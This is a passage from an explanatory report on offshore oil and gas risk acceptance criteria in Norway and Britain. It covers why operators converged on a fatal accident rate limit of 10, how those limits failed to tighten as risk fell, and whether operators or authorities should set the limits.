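The public could see much less. Brighton and colleagues wrote that safety cases were confidential, so they could give only limited detail unless a company had published its own work. They hoped their review would encourage companies to compare methods more openly. HSE and the industry also set up a shared database of offshore leaks. But HSE did not name the installations in its table of risks before and after improvements, so an outside reader cannot look up the safety case for the unattended platform whose estimate stayed at 5.2 in 1,000, or find out why HSE accepted it, if it did.

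## How far operators' criteria converged

British safety cases were confidential, so nobody outside HSE could compare the companies' limits. Norway offers better evidence on whether operators converge when they choose their own criteria, because its regulations have required every operator to set criteria since 1991. By 2021 nearly all Norwegian operators had the same limit on the average risk to workers, although the regulations let them choose the figure.

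### The published values

The table lists the company criteria on record. FAR is the fatal accident rate, or expected deaths per 100 million hours.

| Company or installation | Measure | Value | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all Norwegian operators | Average FAR for everyone on a production installation | 10 | 2021 | Vinnem |
| Most Norwegian operators | FAR for the most exposed group | 20 | 2021 | Vinnem |
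| One Norwegian operator | FAR for the most exposed group | 25 | 2021 | Vinnem |
| Offshore companies in Britain, typical | Highest tolerable individual risk | 1 in 1,000 a year | 2006 | HSE |
| Offshore companies in Britain, typical | Minimum spending to prevent one death | £6 million | 2006 | HSE |
| One British fixed platform | Level above which risk is intolerable | Not published | 1995 | HSE |

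The British evidence is limited because both typical values are 20 years old and come from HSE's assessment principles, which describe industry practice without naming or counting companies. A typical value also doesn't show whether some companies had stricter limits. The Norwegian values are more recent and cover almost the whole group, but Vinnem does not name the operators beside their figures.

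The table lists no company limit on refuge failure. Pape expected companies to adopt HSE's figure of 1 in 1,000 a year, and HSE was still telling inspectors to compare results with it after the 2005 Regulations took effect. Companies probably adopted it, but no published list confirms this.

### Norway's rules

Norway had numerical limits on platform risk ten years before it required operators to set their own. In 1980 the Alexander Kielland, a floating accommodation platform, lost one of its five legs and capsized, killing 123 people. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which then regulated offshore safety, issued a guideline on the safety of platform designs in September 1981.

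The guideline dealt with main safety functions, such as escape routes and the load-bearing structure, which must survive an accident. *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation for the Norwegian regulator, summarises its limits. The probability of losing these functions had to be below 1 in 10,000 a year for each of nine types of accident, and below 1 in 1,000 a year in total.

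Designers used the first figure as a cut-off. In an invented example, explosions on a planned platform are expected to exceed 1 bar four times in 10,000 years, 2 bar 1.5 times and 2.5 bar 0.9 times. The designer may disregard explosions above 2.5 bar because they are rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year, but the escape routes and structure must survive any explosion up to that pressure.

The total limit added little to the separate ones. Nine types of accident at just under 1 in 10,000 each add up to just under 9 in 10,000, so a platform that met all nine limits would also meet the total unless some other kind of accident contributed more than 1 in 10,000.

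The figure of 1 in 10,000 may have come from structural engineering. Abrahamsen and colleagues cite a 2014 talk by Odd Tveit, who traced Norway's risk criteria to the 100-year and 10,000-year waves. Tveit said the classification society Veritas, now DNV, introduced these ideas to the Directorate. Vinnem disputes how the evaluation links the guideline to DNV, and attributes the guideline to a research project in the Directorate's own safety department. Both accounts could be right, since the Directorate could have written the guideline around a number it got from Veritas.

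In 1991 the Directorate issued 14 goal-setting regulations. The one on risk analysis required operators to set safety objectives and risk acceptance criteria, and to use systematic analysis to make sure they met them. Ten years later the Directorate condensed the 14 regulations into four, but the duty to set criteria stayed practically the same.

Today the duty is in section 9 of the Management Regulations. The regulator is now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), previously the Petroleum Safety Authority. Havtil's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* contains the rule and its guideline. Operators, and companies that run mobile installations, must set criteria for:

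- everyone on the installation as a whole, and groups of workers who face particular risk
- loss of main safety functions
- acute pollution
- damage to third parties

Each criterion is an upper limit. The company must consider reducing the risk further even if its results are within the limit. It also may not use a risk calculation to avoid a specific legal requirement, such as those Vinnem cites for free-fall lifeboats and firewater systems. Therefore, an operator cannot replace free-fall lifeboats with a cheaper kind by showing that its FAR would still be below 10.

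The regulator also kept its own limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for losing main safety functions. Norway therefore has a mixed system, in which the regulator limits the risk of losing the platform's vital parts and the operators set the limits on risk to people.

According to Abrahamsen and colleagues, the limits on main safety functions influence design much more than the operators' limits on risk to workers. The operators' limits apply formally, but many are so generous that calculated risks never come near them. The limit of 1 in 10,000 can influence a design even before the analysis is finished, because safety engineers argue for a sturdier layout by warning that the explosion study might otherwise show a risk above the limit.

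In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, Aven and Vinnem (2005) observed that criteria still had a more active role in Norway than in Britain. The common view in Norway was that nobody could do a meaningful risk analysis without them.

### The same limit at nearly every operator

The Norwegian operators' two main criteria complement each other. An average limit of FAR 10 restricts the risk across the whole installation, and a limit of FAR 20 for the most exposed group prevents the company from concentrating too much of that risk on a few people.

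Suppose a platform's average FAR is limited to 10, a fifth of its workers are at FAR 20, and everyone spends the same time aboard. The other four-fifths can average no more than FAR 7.5, because 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 10. If the exposed group is at FAR 25, the others can average no more than 6.25. The operator that chose 25 therefore allows the same average risk across the platform, but a less equal distribution of it.

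Operators can agree more easily on a limit they can all meet with little effort, and FAR 10 is far above the risk on most Norwegian platforms. People spent about 55.5 million hours on Norwegian production installations in 2020, so FAR 10 would mean about 5.6 deaths a year. Vinnem equates the limit with about one death every two years, but that is the result for FAR 1. He estimated the actual risk, including major accidents, at slightly above FAR 1, so the average installation could have been several times as dangerous and still met the limit.

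### Correcting the British figures

Vinnem gives the British limit as 1 in 10,000 a year for existing installations and 1 in 1,000 for new ones, but HSE's limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. He may have swapped the two figures, or used the limit for members of the public, which Abrahamsen and colleagues give as 1 in 10,000.

The mistake reverses the comparison between the two countries. A worker who alternates two weeks aboard with four ashore has an annual risk of 2.9 in 10,000 at FAR 10. If HSE's limit for existing platforms were 1 in 10,000, Norwegian operators would be allowing an average risk nearly three times as high as the British maximum. The correct limit is 1 in 1,000, so the average they allow is less than a third of the British maximum.

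The limits for the most exposed workers are closer to HSE's. On the same rota, FAR 20 is 5.8 in 10,000 a year and FAR 25 is 7.3 in 10,000. For someone who spends alternate fortnights aboard, FAR 20 is 8.8 in 10,000, which is within HSE's limit, and FAR 25 is 1.1 in 1,000, which is slightly above it.

### Rules in other countries

Vinnem calls Norway the only industrialised country that so explicitly requires offshore operators to develop risk acceptance criteria, but Denmark comes close. The Danish rules that Abrahamsen and colleagues quote require the operator or owner to set acceptance criteria for the risk to each employee and for accidents that threaten several employees at once. The criteria must take account of technical and social progress, and the operator or owner must also reduce risks according to the ALARP principle. Ghana copied large parts of the Norwegian regulations, including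 the duty to set criteria.

Canada and Australia adopted the British safety case system. In Canada, operators have proposed "target levels of safety" in the development plans they publish for new fields. Outsiders can therefore see a company's limits before it builds the platform, and can compare them much more easily than those in a confidential British safety case. *Managing Risks through ALARP in Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, a thesis on the industry in Newfoundland and Labrador, traces the influence of both Piper Alpha and the loss of the drilling rig Ocean Ranger on the regulations there. The British regulations contained no numerical limits, so the adoption of safety cases in Canada and Australia does not show that operators there also adopted British numbers.

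American regulators have relied on detailed technical standards instead. Abrahamsen and colleagues knew of no risk acceptance criteria in the American oil and gas industry, but noted that companies there do not usually share such information. Some may have unpublished internal limits.

### One number, several calculations

Two operators with a limit of FAR 10 may calculate the risk differently. Vinnem gives all the Norwegian operators' limits in the same unit, per 100 million hours aboard, including time off, but the limits are comparable only if the operators also count the same hazards. An operator that leaves out helicopter flights, for example, can accept more risk from fires and explosions under the same limit.

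The limit for main safety functions has a similar problem. Abrahamsen and colleagues point out that these functions can be interpreted in different ways, which has led to a lot of discussion, and that nobody has settled what a probability of 1 in 10,000 means in this context.

For example, suppose a platform has two escape routes from the process area. Fires block the northern route 1.5 times in 10,000 years and the southern route 1.2 times. Both figures include the 0.4 times that fires block both routes. If the company counts the escape function as lost only when both routes are blocked, the loss occurs 0.4 times in 10,000 years and the platform meets the limit. If it counts the function as lost when either route is blocked, the loss occurs 1.5 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 2.3 times in 10,000 years and the platform fails.

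The way a company groups accidents can also change whether a design meets the limit. If fires and explosions each defeat the main safety functions 0.8 times in 10,000 years, each meets a limit of once in 10,000 years, but together they exceed it, at 1.6 times. The nine accident types in the 1981 guideline reduced this problem because designers could not invent new categories to make each frequency smaller.

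Abrahamsen and colleagues cite a Dutch exercise in which several consultancies independently calculated the risk from one hazardous plant using the same input, and their results differed by a factor of up to 14. The seven teams that assessed the ammonia plant differed even more on individual accidents. If offshore analysts' results differed by a factor of 14, a platform could have a FAR of 1 in one analysis and 14 in another, and only the first would meet the operators' common limit.

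The Netherlands standardised the risk calculation for onshore plants. Everyone uses the same computer program, with inputs that the authorities prescribe for different situations. This makes results easier to compare, but an error in the program or the inputs affects every plant in the same way.

Britain and the Netherlands also apply their risk limits differently. Ben Ale, a Dutch professor whom Abrahamsen and colleagues quote, found the two countries' limits for hazardous plants numerically similar. But Britain treats its limit as a starting point for discussion, so a company slightly above it can still argue its case, whereas a company that exceeds the Dutch limit has failed.

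HSE has tried to make parts of the offshore calculation more consistent through its guidance on human vulnerability. It considers a consistent set of vulnerability figures essential for uniform risk assessment results, but the figures do not cover how often leaks occur or ignite. Companies that shared a benchmark for the refuge also did not always calculate risk in the same way, since some scaled the failure rate of unattended platforms to the time people spent aboard.

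Norwegian operators and contractors have worked on shared methods through the project Risk informed decision support in development projects (RISP). For familiar designs, RISP relies more on solutions that have worked before and less on a new calculation for each platform. Vinnem reports that its models were meant to give the same level of safety as today's platforms. Companies that use the models should get more consistent designs, even if their formal FAR limits differ.

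### Why the limits are so similar

The simplest explanation for the British limit is that HSE had already published it in its nuclear guidance. A company that proposed a looser limit would have had to defend it to HSE, while adopting HSE's own figure required little explanation.

This does not explain the Norwegian FAR of 10, because Norwegian operators had to set their own limits for the risk to workers, with no official figure to follow. Section 9 requires separate limits for the whole workforce and for exposed groups, which explains why operators have both. It does not explain why nearly all of them chose 10 for the whole workforce and most chose 20 for exposed groups.

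Shared consultants may account for some of the similarity. Consultancies do much of the risk analysis in both countries, and a consultant who has seen one client's criteria can easily suggest them to the next. Consultancies can also spread a common set of measures. For example, the quick method that Crawley and colleagues developed at the consultancy WS Atkins estimates, for each development option, the individual risk for each type of job, the refuge failure rate and the expected number of deaths from construction to abandonment. A company that uses the method will want limits on the same measures, but it still has to choose the values.

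Consultants may not have been the main reason for the common limits. If they had been, their calculations would probably have agreed at least as well as their clients' criteria. In the Dutch exercise, consultants' calculations differed by a factor of 14, while most Norwegian operators had identical limits. This is only rough evidence, because the exercise concerned an onshore plant and probably involved different firms.

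Industry standards give companies a more direct reason to copy each other. NORSOK Z-013, the Norwegian standard for offshore risk analysis, lists what companies should take into account when they set their criteria: the regulations, the ALARP principle, recognised norms for the activity, and the criteria and risk levels in similar industries. Once several operators have a limit of FAR 10, it becomes a recognised norm, and the next operator can cite it to justify choosing the same number. The 2010 edition cannot be the original source of these limits, because operators already had them by about 2000, but earlier editions may have had the same effect.

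Norwegian oilfields usually have several owners, which gives companies another reason to agree on criteria. The operator and its partners in a licence share responsibility for safety, and a company with shares in several fields would find it easier to check the operators if they all used the same criteria. Havtil also asks operators in the same area to cooperate on the principles behind their criteria, so that the criteria are comparable in form and can support joint emergency preparedness. The values can still differ, however, and there is no published account of partners negotiating a FAR limit.

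Companies also have a business reason to avoid strict limits. Vinnem assumes operators keep a high limit because it leaves them free to build unconventional platforms that may protect people less well than current designs. In a presentation, the Petroleum Safety Authority called weak criteria "the right choice from a business perspective". This helps explain why no operator chose a FAR of 3. But if flexibility were all that mattered, some operators would have chosen a limit of 15 or 30 for the average FAR, whereas nearly all chose 10.

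The exact number seems most likely to come from past practice. Abrahamsen and colleagues found that companies typically base their limits on what the industry has done before. An operator that chose a higher figure would have to explain it to the regulator, the unions and its partners, while a lower figure would restrict its designs for no commercial benefit. Copying the existing figure avoids both problems, even if nobody remembers why the first company chose it.

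The arrival of new operators fits this explanation. In 2001 large, experienced companies ran all the production installations in Norwegian waters. In 2005 the government began encouraging smaller companies to enter, and by 2021 most operators had arrived since then. These newcomers had different owners and less experience of Norwegian regulation, yet nearly all the operators still had the same average limit. The newcomers probably adopted an existing figure, since so many companies are unlikely to have chosen the same one independently.

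Platforms designed to have nobody aboard most of the time are a further test of convergence, because operators have less past practice to copy. *Assessment of risk tolerance for future autonomous offshore installations* (2021) compares three versions of a hypothetical platform of this kind, with different amounts of safety equipment. It concludes that no applicable criteria exist for such platforms and that those for manned platforms are unsuitable. Operators in Norway have the same legal duty to set criteria for these platforms, and can draw on the same consultants, standards and licence partners, but they have not yet arrived at a common limit, possibly because few companies have had to choose one.

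## Whether the criteria changed over time

Nearly all Norwegian operators share the same average limit, a fatal accident rate (FAR) of 10, which has not changed for more than 20 years. Its effect may still have changed. A criterion can weaken because a company raises the limit, because the limit no longer constrains anyone, or because the company calculates risk more generously against the same limit.

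In an invented example, a company has a limit of FAR 10 and a platform at FAR 11. It could raise the limit to 12, or leave helicopter flights out of the platform's risk calculation so that its calculated FAR falls to 9. Another company improves its platforms until they average FAR 1 but never revises its limit of 10. Its platforms could then become nine times as dangerous without exceeding the limit.

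There seems to be no published case of an operator raising its risk limit. Evidence from Norway shows limits that had little or no effect on design, and there is a documented British case of risk being calculated less strictly.

### Risk fell while the limits stood still

Vinnem estimates that risk in the Norwegian industry fell almost tenfold while the companies' limits stayed the same. Production installations had 13 deaths in the 20 years before 2001 and two fatal accidents between 2001 and 2020, the last in 2009. On mobile installations, deaths fell from ten to three.

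Risk very probably fell, but these counts alone do not show that it fell tenfold. If each of the two accidents killed one person, deaths on production installations fell by a factor of 6.5. The death rate per hour would then have fallen almost tenfold only if people spent about 50 per cent more hours aboard in the later period. Small counts also vary a lot by chance, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Even if the underlying average had been five fatal accidents in 20 years, there would have been a one in eight chance of two or fewer.

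The gap between the limit and the actual risk is easier to establish. People spent 55.5 million hours on Norwegian production installations in 2020. With that exposure every year, a FAR limit of 10 would allow about 5.6 deaths a year, or 111 over 20 years.

Using statistics up to 2017, Vinnem and a colleague predicted a FAR of just over 1 for production installations and just over 2 for mobile drilling rigs. At the number of hours worked in 2020, a FAR of 1 means about 11 deaths in 20 years, well above the recorded number. The prediction is higher because it includes major accidents, and none had killed anyone on the Norwegian shelf for more than 35 years. The Alexander Kielland capsize killed 123 people, as many as would be expected to die in 222 years at a FAR of 1. Two decades without an accident that deadly are therefore weak evidence about how likely one is. In 2004 a subsea blowout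 at the Snorre A platform could have been very serious, but the crew stopped it in time.

The limit may have been generous from the start. The 13 deaths on production installations between 1981 and 2000 average 0.65 a year, which would equal FAR 10 only if people spent 6.5 million hours a year aboard, less than an eighth of the 2020 figure. If they spent more, the recorded death rate was already below the limit before 2001. This comparison leaves out the risk of major accidents that did not happen, so it cannot show how the limit originally compared with the total risk.

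Operators must also set criteria for acute pollution, but Vinnem found no equally clear fall in environmental risk. The regulator's figures for the Norwegian and Barents Seas were no lower than those for the North Sea.

### How the regulator's own criteria became the binding ones

Vinnem argues that the regulator's requirements for structures and marine systems became the strictest for new platforms because the companies did not tighten their own limits. These requirements concern the loads a platform must withstand without losing its main safety functions. They also indirectly limit the risk to people, since the loss of these functions is the main way an accident kills many people at once.

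A rough calculation shows that the regulator's criteria affect a design before the company's own limit does. Suppose a platform always has 100 people aboard, which gives 876,000 hours of exposure a year. Five types of accident each destroy a main safety function once in 10,000 years, exactly at the regulator's limit, and each accident kills a quarter of the people aboard. The expected loss is 5 × 0.0001 × 25 = 0.0125 deaths a year, or a FAR of 1.4. Helicopter crashes, falls and smaller fires would have to add more than 8 to the FAR before the company's limit had any effect.

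Vinnem thinks the regulator's technical minimum requirements, such as free-fall lifeboats with spare capacity, also offset the companies' high limits. The limits could therefore become irrelevant without making conventional platforms less safe.

This protection is less certain on unattended platforms. Norwegian operators have recently installed some that have very few safety systems and are visited a few times a year by crews from a ship with a gangway. Vinnem expects larger unattended production platforms to follow, and it is unclear how the rules on main safety functions will apply to them. The company's limit on risk to the visiting crew could then determine how much protection they get.

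### Analyses that only confirm what everyone expects

A limit that every normal design meets also affects how companies use risk analysis. The Norwegian regulator wrote in the tender for its 2020 evaluation that companies largely used their analyses for "trivial" verification. It said they compared results with the criteria even when the risk was clearly far below them, instead of using the analyses to understand the platform, compare designs and find improvements. Abrahamsen and colleagues, who carried out the evaluation, agreed that the criteria were mostly trivial to meet and found few or no examples of operators tightening them as safety improved.

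Consultants usually did the calculations, while a separate engineering contractor designed the platform. The consultants sent their report to the contractor for approval, and then it went to the operator. By the time everyone had approved it, the designers had sometimes already made the decisions it was supposed to inform.

*Formålstjenlige risikoanalyser* (2015), by a working group set up by the Norwegian oil industry's trade association, Norsk olje og gass, had described the same problem. It explained that modern fire and explosion models needed very detailed information about the platform, which often did not exist when designers made the most important choices. Analysts also tended to start again with each platform instead of using what they had learned from earlier ones.

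Two of the researchers who wrote the 2020 evaluation also took part in the industry group, so the two reports are not independent. But the group also included staff from six oil companies, who had little obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own analyses.

Late analysis also weakens the duty to keep reducing risk once it is below the limit. In many projects, according to Abrahamsen and colleagues, the search for further improvements began only after analysts had calculated the risk of a nearly finished design. Suppose a fire wall would prevent 0.1 deaths over a platform's life. It costs £200,000 while the layout is on paper, or £2 million per death prevented. Once the yard has started building, it costs £4 million, or £40 million per death prevented. British companies typically used a threshold of £6 million per death prevented, so the company should install the wall in the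 first case but could refuse in the second.

When managers compare a single total with a limit, they can also lose sight of what they are deciding. Abrahamsen and colleagues describe the choice of whether to protect risers against a fire on the sea. Analysts multiply the leak frequency of one riser by the number of risers, so a platform with six might meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year while one with seven exceeds it. For example, if each riser adds 1.5 in 100,000, six give 0.9 in 10,000 and seven give 1.05 in 10,000. The managers are in effect protecting risers only on platforms with at least seven, but they may see only that one total meets the limit and the other doesn't. They have not directly considered whether it is acceptable for a fire to spread between risers and stop people from reaching a lifeboat.

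Some projects worked better than this. Abrahamsen and colleagues report that companies increasingly included explosion specialists and other risk analysts in design teams. These analysts said they had more influence on the design, and project managers found their advice more useful. The teams compared alternatives and often chose the safer one, although they did not always regard this as part of the formal risk-reduction process.

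### Using cost-benefit analysis against accepted practice

Vinnem cites a 2006 review by his own consultancy, Preventor, which found that some companies used cost-benefit analysis to justify not adopting safety measures that were already accepted practice. This is called "negative ALARP" or "reverse ALARP".

Under ALARP, a company normally starts from accepted practice and considers whether it should do more. Under reverse ALARP, it treats accepted practice as optional. In an invented example, fire protection that every comparable platform has would cost £5 million and prevent 0.2 deaths over 20 years. At £25 million per death prevented, the company decides to leave it out. With 100 people aboard, this adds 0.01 expected deaths a year, or about FAR 1.1. If the platform would otherwise have been at FAR 1.2, its risk almost doubles to 2.3 but is still far below a limit of 10.

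If several companies use calculations to justify omitting the same protection, it may stop being accepted practice, and the next company will not need a calculation to omit it. Safety standards can therefore fall even if no company changes its risk limit or makes an error in its analysis.

How often this happened is unknown. The 2006 review attributed the practice to some companies, and HSE met similar arguments in Britain.

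Abrahamsen and colleagues identify a related weakness in how ALARP is ordinarily applied. A standard cost-benefit analysis rejects a measure as soon as its cost exceeds its expected benefit, without testing for gross disproportion. It would reject a £3 million measure with an expected benefit of £1 million, whereas under ALARP the company would still have to show that a cost of three times the benefit was grossly disproportionate.

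### A simplified method with the old criteria inside it

To reduce the number of late and repetitive analyses, the industry association Norsk olje og gass proposed in 2015 to abandon traditional quantitative risk assessment (QRA), including checks against criteria such as FAR and 1 in 10,000 a year. For familiar designs, companies would identify the worst credible accident and build the platform to withstand it, without calculating how often it would occur. They would also assess larger accidents qualitatively. The proposal distinguished between standard, partly standard and novel designs, and required more analysis for less familiar ones.

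The RISP project turned this idea into a method between 2018 and 2020. Abrahamsen and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The project team identifies the hazards and looks for anything unusual about the platform.
2. It checks whether the design falls within the "validity envelope", the set of conditions under which a simplified model applies.
3. If so, the team uses the simplified model and recognised solutions. If not, it does further analysis.

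Suppose the envelope for an explosion model covers process areas of up to 5,000 cubic metres with ordinary pipework. A new area of 4,000 cubic metres is within the size limit but has twice as many pipes as usual, which could make an explosion much stronger. The method is safe only if the team notices the extra pipes in the first step.

The method suits process fires better than explosions. A company can design a platform to withstand the worst process fire that could occur if the shutdown and isolation valves work. But many platforms could not withstand every physically possible explosion, so someone still has to judge which explosions are too unlikely to design for, even if nobody calculates their frequency.

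The risk criteria formally remain under RISP, but the company demonstrates indirectly that it is within its limits. The reasoning is that a recognised solution has already met the criteria on an earlier platform, so a similar platform will meet them too.

Vinnem objected that this replaces continuous improvement with a "good enough" mentality that accepts whatever has worked before. He thought that traditional analysis at least usually ended with some recommendations for reducing risk. RISP's managers replied that their method gave no less attention to improvement than traditional analysis did, but partly conceded that traditional analysis gave it too little. Their reply answers the charge that RISP made things worse, but does not explain how the method would make platforms safer over time.

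For familiar designs, RISP could still be stricter than the formal limits. Existing platforms have a FAR of about 1, so a new platform that is truly as safe would have about a tenth of the risk that a limit of FAR 10 allows. The danger is that today's risk level becomes permanent, even if safer designs become affordable.

### New companies and cheaper oil

Vinnem believes business conditions made companies less willing to go beyond the minimum. In the 2000s, rising oil prices made delays expensive, so large companies often accepted what the regulator wanted rather than risk a long legal dispute that would hold up a new field. The regulator could therefore get improvements even when the companies' formal limits did not require them.

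This changed as smaller companies entered after 2005, attracted by refunds of their exploration costs. According to Vinnem, these companies focused more on costs and were less willing to contribute to joint work on industry standards and safety improvements. The older companies responded by cutting their own specialist departments.

According to Vinnem, oil prices then fell from about $120 a barrel in 2013 and 2014 to nearly $20, and all the companies focused on cutting costs. The regulator warned several times that serious incidents were increasing as a result. The industry long denied any connection, but after a large fire at the Melkøya gas plant in 2020, its representatives conceded that cost-cutting could contribute to such incidents.

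These changes may affect the risk of major accidents even if a platform's design stays the same. According to Vinnem, more than half of the incidents that could have become major accidents began with how people did their work, so staffing, training and contracts all affect the risk. A calculation based on average leak frequencies from earlier years may not reflect the effect of recent cuts.

The evidence for a change in attitudes is mostly Vinnem's judgement, based on long experience of the industry. He gives no measure of companies' willingness to improve before and after prices fell. Production installations also had no fatal accidents between 2010 and 2020, although this is weak evidence about the risk of rare major accidents. Nearly all the operators kept the same limit as new companies arrived and prices fell, which suggests that the limit had little influence on how much they spent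 on safety.

### Britain's refuge benchmark

In Britain, HSE changed how it described the temporary refuge (TR) requirement more than it changed the numerical criterion. The 1992 draft guidance gave a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, but HSE's 2006 assessment principles gave none for the refuge. In its later report on smoke and gas, HSE wrote that current guidance on risk assessment for refuges focused on demonstrating "TR integrity", which it took to mean showing that the refuge would remain usable long enough to plan corrective action or an evacuation.

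To demonstrate integrity, a company might show that its temporary refuge lasts 70 minutes in a particular gas release when people need 60. To calculate the temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF), it must also estimate how often larger releases would make the refuge fail sooner. Any refuge will fail in a big enough accident, so a demonstration of integrity means little unless the company explains which accidents it has left out and why. The company still considers frequency when it chooses the accident, as with the worst credible accident in Norway.

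The old figure also remained in use. In a circular on unattended platforms, issued after the 2005 Regulations to replace an earlier one, HSE still told inspectors to act when the full TRIF was at or near 1 in 1,000 a year. A company that read only the assessment principles could have thought HSE had dropped this benchmark.

The limit on individual risk also stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year. Seven of the 13 installations in HSE's early sample started above it, but the planned improvements would leave only one above it. If the rest of the industry improved in a similar way, the British limit also became easier to meet, but there is no later sample to confirm this.

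HSE's general advice on offshore risk assessment has lasted almost as long as the Norwegian limits. HSE published *Guidance on risk assessment for offshore installations* in 2006, and its index *Offshore information sheets* still listed the document in 2025. HSE's web page *Fire, explosion and risk assessment* describes the guidance as advice for managers and safety engineers on what makes an assessment suitable and sufficient.

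### Looser and stricter calculations

The circular on unattended platforms is the clearest evidence that calculations became looser while the numerical criterion stayed the same. For these platforms, some companies scaled down the TRIF in proportion to the time people spent aboard. The circular proves that this practice existed, but not that it was spreading.

Other changes made the calculation stricter. HSE inspectors found defective ventilation dampers in 2005 and 2006. HSE then recommended testing fire dampers at least once a month and set a reliability target equivalent to safety integrity level 2, which allows at most one failure in 100 demands. Companies had already assumed similar reliability, but they now had to test the dampers often enough to support that figure.

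The Energy Institute's standard test for air leakage can have a similar effect. Suppose a company has assumed 0.35 air changes an hour, but the test measures 0.5. If the gas outside is at twice its lower flammable limit, the refuge would be impaired after 35 minutes instead of 49. The company's TRIF may then rise, even though neither the refuge nor the benchmark has changed.

HSE's definition of impairment has also become more demanding. Under the test in HSE's report on heat, people must still be able to make rational decisions. A company that adopts this test but keeps its limit at 1 in 1,000 a year has in effect tightened its criterion. The same limit can therefore become stricter in one part of the calculation and looser in another, and comparing published limits over time would not show either change.

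### What accident trends can show

According to Vinnem, safety in the British offshore industry improved considerably after Piper Alpha, as it did in Norway after the Alexander Kielland accident. The Norwegian record makes it difficult to credit the risk criteria, because companies there did not tighten their limits during the two decades in which deaths fell. The regulator's structural criteria, better equipment and changes in working practices are all more likely causes of the fall.

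The average FAR between 2007 and 2017 was closer to 1 than to 10 across the countries that report to the International Regulators' Forum, a group of offshore safety regulators. Hardly any of these countries require operators to set criteria as explicitly as Norway does, so the others must have reached fairly low death rates without such a rule.

In Britain, companies wrote their criteria at the same time as they upgraded refuges, reorganised safety management and adapted to a new regulator. There was no comparable group of British platforms that made the other changes but had no risk criteria, so accident statistics cannot separate the effect of the criteria from the effects of those changes.

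Major accidents are also too rare for a useful comparison. If 200 installations each had a refuge that failed on average once in 2,000 years, the industry would average one failure every ten years, and the chance of no failures in 20 years would be 14 per cent. If the criteria halved the failure rate, that chance would rise to 37 per cent. Twenty years without a refuge failure would therefore be only modest evidence that the criteria had worked.

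Leaks are much more common, so trends in them appear sooner, but leak counts measure something different. A company can reduce its TRIF by strengthening the refuge, without preventing any leaks. It can also reduce leaks through better maintenance while its limits stay the same. Abrahamsen and colleagues note that a substantial share of leaks on Norwegian installations occur during maintenance and testing. Companies make little use of numerical limits for this kind of work. They rely mostly on procedures and simple risk matrices, which rate the likelihood and severity of an accident in broad categories.

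## The argument over whether operators or authorities should set the criteria

Norwegian operators kept the same limits on the risk to workers for more than 20 years while the risk fell. Specialists there disagree about the remedy. Some would leave the limits to the operators, some want the authorities to set them, and some would have no fixed limits. Most of the published arguments come from a few researchers and consultants, including Vinnem, who has changed his mind.

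### The case for the operators

Norway's system is based on internal control, the principle that each company is responsible for identifying and controlling its own hazards. The company must have a documented management system and be able to show that it complies with the rules. It seems natural that a company responsible for the risk should also decide how much risk is acceptable.

Abrahamsen and colleagues report that until 1980 several Norwegian authorities wrote detailed rules without coordinating them. The rules sometimes conflicted, held back new technology and took a lot of inspection to enforce, and people came to see safety partly as the authorities' job. A reform in 1985 made licence holders responsible for safety and operators fully responsible for daily operations. An official limit on the risk to workers could partly undo this reform, because a company that met the limit could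 claim that the state considered its platform safe.

Operators also know more about their own installations than authorities do. Vatn's *A discussion of the acceptable risk problem* explains that the Norwegian rules let the operator decide which accidents need a criterion, so it has to take responsibility for the choice. One example is a limit on the probability that a supply boat cannot rescue someone who falls overboard. An operator knows whether its platform depends on a supply boat for rescue, but an authority writing one rule for every platform may not.

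Operators' knowledge of particular platforms only helps if they use it. Vatn thought companies often set rather arbitrary criteria that did not reflect their real preferences. The nearly universal limit of FAR 10 also suggests that operators made little use of what they knew.

Another argument is that an official limit can become a target. Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023), in *Risikoakseptkriterier*, warn that a limit meant as a maximum can in practice discourage companies from reducing risk further. Companies may also improve the calculated figure at the expense of safety. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of shutdown valves. Each extra valve is another place where gas could leak, so it raises the calculated leak frequency, but it can also make maintenance safer because workers need fewer steps to isolate the equipment. A company close to a strict limit might leave the valves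 out to get a better figure, even if this made the platform more dangerous.

Limits that companies set themselves can have the same effects, but loose ones rarely force such a choice. The problem is therefore an argument against strict numerical limits, whoever sets them.

Internal control does not rule out official limits. Vinnem reports a common view that the authorities could not define tolerable risk, because the regulations made the operator and its licence partners responsible for safety. But the regulator already sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the loss of main safety functions, and Norway's civil protection directorate has set risk limits for hazardous plants on land. The operators' argument therefore depends more on their knowledge and on the side effects of official limits than on the principle of internal control.

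### The expected-utility argument for the authorities

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, reached the opposite conclusion using expected utility theory. This theory assigns a value to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. A rational decision-maker chooses the option with the highest total. Both researchers also helped write the 2020 evaluation for the regulator, which explains the economic reasoning. The argument has five steps:

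1. A company chooses the level of safety that has the highest expected utility for the company.
2. It counts its own losses from an accident, such as wrecked equipment and lost production.
3. Other people also lose, for example if an oil spill ruins a fishery. Economists call these losses negative externalities because the company that causes them does not take them into account.
4. Preventing an accident is therefore worth less to the company than to society, so the company stops investing in safety sooner.
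5. A limit that suits the company is looser than one that suits society.

In the invented example below, a major accident costs society £3 billion, of which the company bears £1 billion. Each total is the yearly cost of the safety measures plus the expected yearly loss from accidents.

| Safety measures | Cost per year | Accidents per 1,000 years | Company's total per year | Society's total per year |
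|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | £1 million | 4 | £5 million | £13 million |
| Standard | £2 million | 2 | £4 million | £8 million |
| Enhanced | £4 million | 1 | £5 million | £7 million |
| Maximum | £8 million | 0.5 | £8.5 million | £9.5 million |

The company's total is lowest with the standard measures, while society's is lowest with the enhanced ones. If each based a limit on its preference, the company would allow two accidents in 1,000 years and society only one.

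The company's limit would probably be looser still, perhaps four or more accidents in 1,000 years, so that it could choose cheaper designs. Abrahamsen and colleagues question whether it is rational for an operator to keep tightening its own limits, since it would be committing itself to requirements whose cost it could not foresee.

Even a company that paid for all the damage from an accident would have a reason to set weak limits, because it would gain little by restricting its own future choices. This reason may explain the unchanged Norwegian limits better than the difference between private and social losses does.

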